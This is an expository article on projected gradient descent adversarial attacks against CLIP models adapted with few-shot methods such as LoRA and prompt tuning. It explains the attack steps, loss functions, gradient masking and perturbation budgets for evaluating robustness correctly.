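# Projected gradient descent attacks on CLIP-style models during few-shot adaptation

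## CLIP as a classifier, few-shot adaptation and adversarial images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. It can classify images into almost any set of categories, because the user supplies the categories as short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Where it does poorly, a handful of labelled images per category is often enough to adapt it. Like other neural image classifiers, CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial images, which contain pixel changes too small for a person to notice but large enough to make the classifier wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common method of searching for such changes. Researchers report the model's accuracy on the altered images as a measure of its robustness, but that accuracy also depends on the settings of the search.

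### Two encoders and a similarity score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. Both kinds of embedding have the same number of dimensions, so images and texts can be represented in one space. The image encoders that matter most for work on adaptation are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Their names give the size of the network and the width of the patches in pixels. ViT-B/16 is a base-size model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/32 is a base-size model with 32-pixel patches, and ViT-L/14 is a larger model with 14-pixel patches.

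CLIP's pre-training is contrastive. A batch of N image-text pairs allows N × N pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity between the image and text vectors of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the model had to match each image to the right text among 32,768 candidates.

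Classification reuses this ability. For K classes, the user writes one description per class and passes each through the text encoder to get embeddings t₁ to t_K. The image encoder turns the image x into an embedding f. The probability of class k is then a softmax over the cosine similarities:

p(k | x) = exp(cos(f, tₖ) / γ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, tⱼ) / γ)

The sum runs over all K classes, and the prediction is the class with the highest probability. This is zero-shot classification, since it needs no labelled image of any class. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. The K text embeddings are the weight vectors, which can be computed once and stored. An attacker who alters only the image is therefore attacking an ordinary classifier with a fixed last layer.

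The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, includes both the bird and the machine called a crane. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the label alone.

CLIP divides the cosine similarities by a small number γ, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without this step the softmax would be nearly flat. Radford and colleagues started γ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it at 0.01 or above so that the similarities are never scaled up more than a hundredfold. If two classes have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the better match gets a probability of 51% at γ = 1, 67% at γ = 0.07 and 99.3% at γ = 0.01. The temperature doesn't change which class wins, but it does change the loss and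 its gradient, which a PGD attack uses. Most papers write the temperature as τ. The notation γ comes from *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025), which uses τ for a setting of adversarial training.

### Adapting CLIP with a few labelled images

Zero-shot accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) reports that ViT-B/16 reaches 92.9% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, and 47.5% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Few-shot adaptation is meant to close such gaps with little labelled data. The training set has the same small number of labelled images for every class, usually between 1 and 16, called the number of shots. A 16-shot training set for ImageNet has 16,000 images, compared with 1.28 million in the full training set.

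Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p(k | x) for an image x with correct class k. The methods differ in which parameters they train.

Prompt tuning changes the input and leaves the encoders' weights frozen. CoOp, which popularized the approach for CLIP, replaces the hand-written words around the class name with trainable vectors (Zanella and Ben Ayed test versions with 4 and 16 of them). Tuning only the text prompts changes the class embeddings, but every image, perturbed or not, keeps the same embedding. Other methods also insert trainable tokens among the image patches. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this to improve robustness, and derives the text tokens from the image tokens by a linear projection so that both change together.

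CLIP adapters mostly work on the encoders' output features. CLIP-Adapter adds a small trainable network after the encoders. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the labelled images, compares each test image with them, and blends the resulting class scores with those from the text descriptions. Adapters need few resources to train, but Zanella and Ben Ayed object that their accuracy depends on settings tuned separately for each dataset. This tuning uses extra labelled images, which a few-shot method should not need.

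Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the weights inside the encoders, though only in a restricted way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed it for large language models. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds a correction BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x to that layer, the output becomes

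h = W₀x + BAx

Training adjusts only A and B. Implementations also multiply BA by a constant scaling factor. The image encoder of the ViT-B models has matrices of 768 by 768. For each one, a rank of 2 gives B 768 × 2 parameters and A 2 × 768, so training adjusts 3,072 parameters, about half of one percent of the 589,824 in the full matrix.

Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model starts identical to the pre-trained one, and training on a few examples only has to adjust behaviour that is already useful. Setting both matrices to zero would give the same starting point but would block training, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. With A random, the first update can move B away from zero, and A begins to change after that.

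After training, one can add BA to W₀ and store the sum. The resulting model has the same architecture, size and speed as the original CLIP, so an attack that runs on CLIP also runs on the LoRA-adapted model without modification.

### The CLIP-LoRA recipe

Zanella and Ben Ayed's version, CLIP-LoRA, has become the usual undefended baseline for work on adversarial LoRA training. It adds rank-2 matrices to the query, key and value attention matrices in every layer of both encoders. With twelve layers in each encoder and a text encoder 512 wide, it trains about 184,000 parameters. The learning rate starts at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and follows a cosine schedule, the batch size is 32, and dropout randomly zeroes a quarter of the inputs to each LoRA module. Training runs for 500 iterations per shot, so 500 at one shot and 8,000 at sixteen. The class descriptions are always "a photo of a [class name]".

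Ghiasvand and colleagues describe CLIP-LoRA as adapting all the matrices in both encoders. Zanella and Ben Ayed say they adapt only the query, key and value matrices, because few-shot data provides little supervision. These descriptions differ, so anyone reproducing a result would need to check which matrices the code adapts.

Because the iteration count is fixed, the number of passes over the training data varies widely between datasets. At 16 shots, 8,000 batches of 32 make 16 passes over the ImageNet subset but 1,600 passes over EuroSAT, which has only ten classes and therefore 160 images. All the settings stay the same across the study's eleven datasets. Much of the recipe's appeal as a baseline is that it hasn't been tuned to a particular task.

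Its clean accuracy, meaning the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, rises with the number of shots on most tasks. These are some of Zanella and Ben Ayed's results for ViT-B/16, in percent, averaged over three random seeds for the adapted models:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
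| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 47.5 | 72.3 | 84.9 | 92.1 |
| Aircraft (aircraft types) | 24.7 | 30.2 | 37.9 | 54.7 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 86.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 65.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 83.0 |

The gains are largest where zero-shot CLIP is weak. Adaptation does slight harm on Food101, and Zanella and Ben Ayed suggest this may be because no regularisation keeps the model near its starting point. The strongest rival at 16 shots, a prompt-tuning method called PLOT++, averages 82.1%, so CLIP-LoRA's lead in accuracy is small, but it trains much faster. Training on 16-shot ImageNet takes 50 minutes for CLIP-LoRA, 2 hours for CoOp and 15.5 hours for PLOT++, all on the same type of GPU. These times come from each method's original code and depend on how long each method is set to train as well as how long each update takes.

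### Adversarial images and robust accuracy

These clean figures don't measure how the models behave when someone has altered the image on purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into error. By its more precise definition, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two images is at most some small number ε. For CLIP, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is called the budget. The difference δ = x′ − x is called the perturbation. The budget has to be small enough that anyone would still recognize a photo of a dog as a photo of a dog; otherwise the model's new answer might not be an error. The attacks relevant to few-shot CLIP change only the pixels and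 leave the class descriptions as they are.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the full model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. For an adapted CLIP, those parameters include the prompt tokens, adapter or LoRA matrices as well as the pre-trained weights. OpenAI has published the pre-trained weights, so it is realistic to assume the attacker has them, but the adapted parameters may well be private. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming full access by citing a long-standing principle of security research, that a defence should not rely on the secrecy of its own design. They add that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a less informed one, but not the reverse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives a more practical reason for the setting's popularity,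 which is that it permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement of a defence.

In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) define robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. They note that computing it exactly is generally infeasible. Random sampling does not help much because robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation. A model can classify an image correctly under thousands of random noise patterns and still fail on a pattern computed from its gradient.

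Researchers therefore run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This measured share is an upper bound on the ideal quantity, because the model certainly fails on any image where the attack succeeds but may also fail on images where the search was too weak to find a working perturbation. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen step size or number of iterations can make a model look more robust than it is.

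Robust accuracy depends on the attack and its settings as well as the model. Even a modest reduction in the attack's computation can change the result. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs, requires a lot of computation, so *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's own scores for the same models. Changing both the attack and the perturbation budget can make a much larger difference. Ghiasvand and colleagues test the same CLIP-LoRA model with a single-step attack at a large budget and with PGD at a smaller one, and get two very different robust accuracies.

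## How a PGD perturbation is built against CLIP

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD both use the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. FGSM changes every value once, by the full budget ε. PGD takes smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and keeps the total change within ε.

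### The steps of the algorithm

Let x be the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct class. The ε-box is the set of images in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in x. An attack with k steps, written PGD-k, runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting image x₀. A zero start uses x itself. A random start adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
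2. Run the current image xᵢ through the image encoder, compare its embedding with the K class embeddings, and compute the loss for class y.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels. This gives a gradient with one entry for each pixel value.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by the step size α in that direction.
5. Project the result onto the ε-box by returning any value that has moved too far to the nearest one allowed.
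6. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
7. Go back to step 2 until the attack has taken k steps, then check how the model classifies the final image.

With Π standing for steps 5 and 6, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

Projection and clipping each confine a pixel value to an interval. The original value lies in both intervals, so the order of the two operations makes no difference. CLIP's preprocessing shifts and rescales the colour channels. The attacker can treat this step as the first layer of the model, so that ε and α apply to ordinary pixel values.

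*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) notes that attackers use both kinds of start. A random start lets the attacker restart PGD from several different points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried this on a network they had trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits. With 40 steps per run, accuracy was 93.2% after one run and 90.4% after 20.

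Some published versions of the update are wrong if copied literally. Mądry and colleagues write the gradient at the original image x, which would give every step the same direction. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025), a method for adversarial LoRA training of CLIP, correctly takes it at the current image. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines its clipping function as min(x, ε), which limits increases but not decreases, although projection has to limit both.

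### FGSM as the one-step case

FGSM is the older method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as linear near the image. If g is the gradient at x, a perturbation δ raises the loss by about the sum of gⱼδⱼ over all pixel values j. Each δⱼ can be anything from −ε to ε, so the product gⱼδⱼ is largest when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. The best perturbation under this approximation gives the image

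x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

PGD produces the same image if it starts at x and takes one step with α = ε.

Such small changes can have a large effect because, under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and an image has many entries. CLIP's ViT-B models take 224 × 224 images with three colour channels, or 150,528 values. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.020 in cosine similarity. Under the same approximation, FGSM at ε = 1/255 can remove this lead if the lead changes by an average of just 0.000034 per unit of change in a pixel value. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

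Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the score is linear in the input. A neural network is only roughly linear across the ε-box, so the sign of the gradient at x may be wrong for some pixels farther from x. Mądry and colleagues present PGD as the more powerful multi-step variant and credit its form to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. In their tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under PGD-7 at the same budget.

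### A worked example with two pixels

In this example, an image has only two pixel values, and the correct class leads the runner-up by 0.020 in cosine similarity. This lead is called the margin, and the model misclassifies the image once it falls below zero. The loss gradient is (3, −1). For simplicity, the margin falls linearly at the same rates, by 3 per unit increase in pixel 1 and by 1 per unit decrease in pixel 2. The budget is 2/255 and the step size is 1/255.

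The signs of the gradient are (+, −), so each step brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2 by 1/255. The margin falls by (3 + 1)/255, or about 0.016, per step. The last column gives the probability of the correct class, assuming only two classes and a temperature γ of 0.01.

| Step | Total change, in units of 1/255 | Margin | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.020 | 88% |
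| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.004 | 61% |
| 2 | (2, −2) | −0.011 | 24% |
| 3 | (3, −3), projected back to (2, −2) | −0.011 | 24% |

The attack succeeds at the second step, and later steps can't lower the margin further. FGSM reaches the same point in one step because the margin is linear. Following the raw gradient instead of its sign would leave part of the budget unused. Pixel 1 would change by 2/255 but pixel 2 by only a third as much, and the margin would end at −0.006. Clipping can also weaken the attack. If pixel 2 starts black, it can't get darker, and changing pixel 1 alone lowers the margin only to about −0.004.

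PGD does better than FGSM when the margin isn't linear. Suppose darkening pixel 2 lowers the margin only for the first 1.5/255, and further darkening raises it at five times the rate. FGSM jumps to (2, −2), where the margin is 0.0004 and the model is still correct. PGD reaches the same point after two steps, but the gradient for pixel 2 has changed sign there, so the third step brightens that pixel to −1. The margin drops to −0.007, and the model misclassifies the image. A fourth step would darken the pixel again and make the model correct, so it is safer to keep the image with the lowest margin than the last one.

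### The gradient through CLIP's softmax

For CLIP, the gradient starts from the similarity scores. Let z be the image embedding f scaled to length 1, and let the class embeddings t₁ to t_K also have length 1. The cosine similarity of the image with class k is then the dot product z · tₖ, and the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(z · t_y)/γ + ln Σₖ exp(z · tₖ / γ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z is −t_y/γ. The derivative of the second is the average of the vectors tₖ/γ, weighted by the softmax probabilities pₖ. Together they give

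∂L/∂z = (1/γ)(Σₖ pₖtₖ − t_y)

The attack moves the image embedding away from the correct description and towards the average of all the descriptions, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the bracket equals the sum of pₖ(tₖ − t_y) over the wrong classes, so each wrong class is weighted by its probability. At γ = 0.01, a class that trails the nearest wrong class by 0.03 in cosine similarity gets only 5% of that class's weight, so the gradient mostly points towards the nearest wrong class. A larger γ would spread the weight over more classes.

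Two more steps lead from z back to the pixels. With v for the gradient at z, the gradient at the unscaled embedding f is

∂L/∂f = (v − (z · v)z) / ‖f‖

The subtraction removes the part of v that points along z, because changing the length of f does not change any cosine similarity. Backpropagation through the image encoder then multiplies the remaining vector by the transpose of the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the pixels. PGD takes the sign of the result.

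Papers on CLIP often describe this as maximising a contrastive loss. For example, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) formulates PGD with a contrastive loss between the perturbed image embedding and the clean text embedding. When the attacker compares one image with K class descriptions, that loss is the cross-entropy above.

### Small temperatures and vanishing gradients

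When the model is very confident in the correct class y, 1 − p_y is close to zero and so is the gradient. If only one wrong class j has a non-negligible probability, the gradient at z is (1 − p_y)/γ times the vector t_j − t_y. The table shows how quickly the factor (1 − p_y)/γ shrinks at γ = 0.01, the smallest temperature that CLIP's training allowed.

| Lead of correct class in cosine similarity | Probability of wrong class | Factor (1 − p_y)/γ |
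|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.02 | 12% | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.0045% | 0.0045 |
| 0.20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002 |

This affects PGD only because computers store numbers with limited precision. In exact arithmetic it would make no difference, since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace failures of cross-entropy attacks to rounding and to underflow, where a number is too small to store and becomes zero.

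CLIP often runs in 16-bit precision, which makes both problems worse. If the softmax also runs in 16 bits, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its lead reaches about 0.08, and the part of the gradient that moves the embedding away from that class disappears. At a lead of 0.20, the probability of the wrong class is also too small to store, so the whole gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image doesn't move. In 32-bit precision, rounding to 1 starts at a lead of about 0.17.

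This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients are too small or misleading for the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein demonstrated it on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran PGD-100 several times, dividing the model's class scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. Without rescaling, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing the model's decisions.

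An attacker can do the same to CLIP by raising γ in the attack loss. Yu and colleagues build on a method that sets the scale automatically, by dividing the scores by the difference between the two largest. For CLIP, this means setting γ to the top class's current lead in cosine similarity. With two classes, the wrong one then has a probability of 27% in the loss, however confident the model is. Yu and colleagues instead choose the scale to minimise a bound on the relative error. Their experiments use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and do not include CLIP.

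Few-shot adaptation may make large leads for the correct class more common, because cross-entropy on a small training set keeps falling as those leads grow. Counting the zeros in the gradient, as Croce and Hein did, takes little compute and helps check whether this has become a problem.

### Which loss to maximise

Cross-entropy is the usual loss, but PGD works with any loss that has a useful gradient. The table compares four options for CLIP. Here qₖ is the probability CLIP assigns to class k for the clean image, j is the wrong class with the highest score, and z_clean is the clean image's embedding, normalized to length 1.

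| Loss | Gradient at z | Needs the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (1/γ)(Σₖ pₖtₖ − t_y) | Yes |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | (1/γ) Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)tₖ | No |
| Margin, z · t_j − z · t_y | t_j − t_y | Yes |
| Cosine distance from the clean embedding, 1 − z · z_clean | −z_clean | No |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. FAP, the few-shot prompt-learning method of Zhou and colleagues, perturbs training images to increase the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The gradient has the same form as that of cross-entropy, with the clean prediction in place of the true label. It is zero at the clean image, where the two predictions are equal, so the attack needs a random start. KL divergence is less suitable for testing because, if the model misclassifies the clean image, moving away from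 that prediction may lead to the correct class. FAP's test procedure uses cross-entropy with the true label.

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is positive exactly when the model is wrong. When computed on cosine similarities, it involves neither exponentials nor γ, so its gradient at z does not shrink as the model gets more confident. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained for robustness. Under the version of PGD that most often produced the lowest accuracy, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest class scores, so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss. Average accuracy with DLR was 50.47%, about the same as with the plain margin, but its failures on individual models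 were less severe.

With a gap of four points, an evaluation that uses only cross-entropy can noticeably overstate robustness, though the margin loss is not stronger on every model. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps on the margin loss and 45.8% after only 20 steps on cross-entropy. The margin loss uses one wrong class at a time, while cross-entropy uses all of them. Running both attacks and counting an image as robust only if both fail on it removes the need to guess which will work better.

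An attack on the embedding needs neither labels nor class descriptions. Zhou, Bai and colleagues describe two such methods, Co-Attack and Adversarial Prompt Tuning (AdvPT), which push the clean and perturbed image embeddings apart by maximising a KL divergence between them. A simpler option is to maximise their cosine distance. This also needs a random start, because the gradient at the clean image points entirely along z and the scaling in f removes that component, leaving a gradient of zero.

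The attacker can perturb an image in this way without knowing which classes the model will have to choose between. But a large move in the embedding space may not bring the image closer to any wrong description. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports that models trained on attacks guided by the class texts became more robust than models trained on attacks that used only image embeddings. That comparison doesn't directly measure which attack is stronger.

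### Attacking the adapted model

A white-box attack has to differentiate through every adapted part between the pixels and the loss. These parts include LoRA matrices in the image encoder, trained tokens among the image patches, and adapters applied to the image features. With Tip-Adapter, they also include the comparison with the stored features, because its result depends on the image.

The attacker usually doesn't need to backpropagate through text prompts or LoRA matrices in the text encoder, because they affect only the class embeddings, which stay fixed during the attack. CoCoOp is an exception. This prompt-tuning method produces a different text prompt for every image, so its class embeddings change with the pixels and the attacker has to backpropagate through the text encoder as well. The attacker also has to use the adapted embeddings. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial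 Prompt Tuning* (2024) cites an earlier finding that CLIP's robustness is sensitive to the prompt used at inference. FAP's test attack uses both the trained image tokens and the trained text tokens.

Computing the attack on CLIP before adaptation gives a transfer attack, which can make the adapted model look much more robust than it is. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD-7 reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when they computed the gradients on that network, but only to 86.0% when they computed them on a copy trained on clean images. A network trained from scratch may differ more from its copy than an adapted CLIP does from the original, so the gap could be smaller for CLIP.

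Transferred images sometimes fool a model more often than images built on the model itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM images. It misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images built on itself and 19.6% of those built on the original model, probably because a single step missed many of the trained model's worst perturbations. If a transfer attack does better than a white-box attack in an evaluation of CLIP, the white-box attack probably needs fixing.

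During adversarial training with LoRA, perturbations computed on the original CLIP are correct for the first batch, because BA starts at 0, but they go out of date as A and B change. Umrajkar therefore recomputes the attack on the current adapted model for every batch, and Ji and colleagues compute theirs before each update of A and B.

AdvPT (*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, 2023) trains only text prompts, so it can perturb the images once, before training. It stores the embeddings of the perturbed images and then discards the image encoder for the rest of training. The stored embeddings stay valid because the image encoder never changes and the attack loss doesn't involve the text. A white-box test of the finished model still needs the image encoder and new perturbations, because the trained prompts have changed the class embeddings and therefore the decision boundaries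 an attacker would try to cross.

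## What the perturbation budget means

The budget ε is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, which is its largest entry in absolute value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxⱼ |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 is one level on that scale, the smallest change such a file can record.

### ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets

An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σⱼ δⱼ²). The two kinds of budget permit different changes. If each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 1/255, the ℓ2 norm is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could make the same change, or could change two values from 0 to 1, which an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 would not allow.

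The reverse comparison can also mislead. Tests on small images often use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a CLIP image, that budget changes each value by a third of a level.

Work on CLIP mostly uses ℓ∞. For example, Zhou and colleagues' FAP allows any image within ε of the clean image in ℓ∞ distance. Ji and colleagues, who attack the vision-language model BLIP, write the constraint for a general p-norm and add that ε is usually below 8/255. They almost certainly mean ℓ∞, because their attack steps by the sign of the gradient and limits each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 budget of 8/255 would allow an average change of only about a fiftieth of an 8-bit intensity level per value on an image of CLIP's input size.

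### Why one level is often enough

Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ‖g‖₁ is its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its 150,528 entries. Because the sum has so many terms, a budget as small as 1/255 can be enough for an attack to succeed.

If an attacker adds ε or −ε to each value at random, the loss typically changes by about ε‖g‖₂. When the gradient entries follow a bell curve, ‖g‖₁ is about 310 times ‖g‖₂ for an image of this size. Random noise would then need a size of about 310 levels to match a one-level attack, which is more than the 256 levels in the whole pixel scale.

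A perturbation of one level can also remove most of CLIP's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP (ViT-B/32) on eleven datasets with PGD-100 at 1/255, and average accuracy fell from 61.91% to 4.26%. On ImageNet it fell from 62.10% to 1.57%, and on the aircraft dataset from 19.20% to zero. Accuracy under attack was highest on Caltech101, where it fell from 91.50% to 26.23%.

### Pixel scales and normalised inputs

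A value of ε is meaningful only for a particular pixel scale. Some papers scale pixels from 0 to 255 and write ε = 8, while others scale them from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Mądry and colleagues use both scales in one paper, with ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

CLIP adds another scale because OpenAI's preprocessing code subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation before an image enters the encoder. This table gives the standard deviations and the size of a one-level change after the division.

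| Channel | Standard deviation | One level (1/255) after normalisation | Pixel change if ε = 1/255 applies after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2686 | 0.0146 | 0.27 levels |
| Green | 0.2613 | 0.0150 | 0.26 levels |
| Blue | 0.2758 | 0.0142 | 0.28 levels |

An attack that adds its perturbation to the normalised input without converting ε is only about 0.27 times as large as its stated budget. A nominal 4/255 becomes roughly 1/255 in pixel terms. Saving the image to an ordinary file would erase a nominal 1/255 perturbation, because a change of 0.27 levels rounds to zero.

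Attacking normalised inputs with an unconverted ε is a hard mistake to spot from the results, because the accuracies are too high but still plausible. A mistake such as using ε = 1 on pixels from 0 to 1 would be easier to notice, since the attacker could replace the whole image and accuracy would fall to near zero.

Treating normalisation as the model's first layer lets the attacker perturb pixel values between 0 and 1, so ε needs no rescaling. An attacker who perturbs the normalised input instead has to divide both ε and the step size by each channel's standard deviation. The clipping limits also have to change, because normalised values run from about −1.8 to 2.1. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 would raise every value below the channel's mean to the mean, which would damage the image badly and lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the attack.

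### Why CLIP studies use small budgets

RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, and studies of CLIP mostly use values between 1/255 and 4/255, partly because of image size. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 × 32 pixels and has 3,072 values, and a CLIP image has 49 times as many. Changing every value of a CLIP image by one level therefore gives the same ℓ2 norm as changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by seven levels.

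A larger image also gives the attacker more freedom at the same ε. Suppose each pixel of a small image is the average of a 7 × 7 block in a larger one. The attacker can reproduce any perturbation of the small image in the larger one by changing all 49 pixels in each block by the same amount as the corresponding small-image pixel. The attacker can also change pixels within a block by different amounts, so the larger image allows many more perturbations.

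There would also be little to learn from testing undefended CLIP at larger budgets. Its average accuracy is already only 4.26% at 1/255, so most accuracies at 8/255 would be zero.

Few-shot defences are also limited. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their tests that prompt tuning needs more training data to resist stronger attacks. Their budget of 1/255 is also partly a convention. They take it from earlier work on the robustness of CLIP, which makes their results easier to compare with that work. A real attacker need not stay within 1/255, because changes of two or four levels are also hard to see in most photographs.

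### Training budget and test budget

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images perturbed to raise its current loss, also has a perturbation budget. The training budget limits the perturbations the model learns from, and the test budget limits those used to evaluate it afterwards. The two can differ, and a single ε in a paper may refer to either.

If the test budget is larger than the training budget, the model can face larger perturbations than any it was trained on. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit classifier was at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the test budget passed that value. If the training budget is larger, the model's robust accuracy may look good, but training may have reduced its clean accuracy in exchange for protection that the test doesn't measure.

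Training and testing can use the same budget and still differ in other ways, such as which classes they cover. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss during adversarial prompt tuning on Caltech101, with attacks at 4/255, training on some classes and keeping the others for testing. The loss on perturbed images of the training classes stayed stable. On perturbed images of the new classes, it rose as training went on, and the gap between the losses on perturbed and clean images widened. Chen and colleagues attribute this to features that resist attacks on the training classes but don't carry over to others. Robustness at 4/255 on one set of classes is therefore weak evidence of robustness at the same budget on another.

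Ghiasvand and colleagues use different training and test budgets for AdvCLIP-LoRA, their method for adversarial training of LoRA matrices. They list training budgets of 1/255 and 10/255, and PGD test budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Two of their ImageNet results are hard to reconcile without knowing which training budget applies to each. Both come from 16-shot models that update the training perturbation ten times before each weight update (τ = 10):

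| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 67.00% | PGD-20 at 2/255 | 57.56% |
| ViT-B/32 | 66.06% | PGD-2 at 1/255 | 29.48% |

The ViT-B/32 model was attacked with half the budget and a tenth of the steps used on the ViT-B/16 model, yet it kept only about half as much accuracy. The architecture probably doesn't explain this, since Zhou and colleagues found that FAP was no more robust on ViT-B/16 than on ViT-B/32. The ViT-B/16 model may have been trained with a larger budget, or the two tests may have used different pixel scales, since Ghiasvand and colleagues don't specify whether ε applies before or after normalisation. Until someone settles this, the two figures can't be treated as points on the same curve.

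### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

For a fixed model, true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε increases. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 2/255, so a larger budget only adds to the attacker's options. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack at the larger budget has missed perturbations that fool the model. This rule doesn't apply when a separate model is trained for each budget, because those models may differ in other ways.

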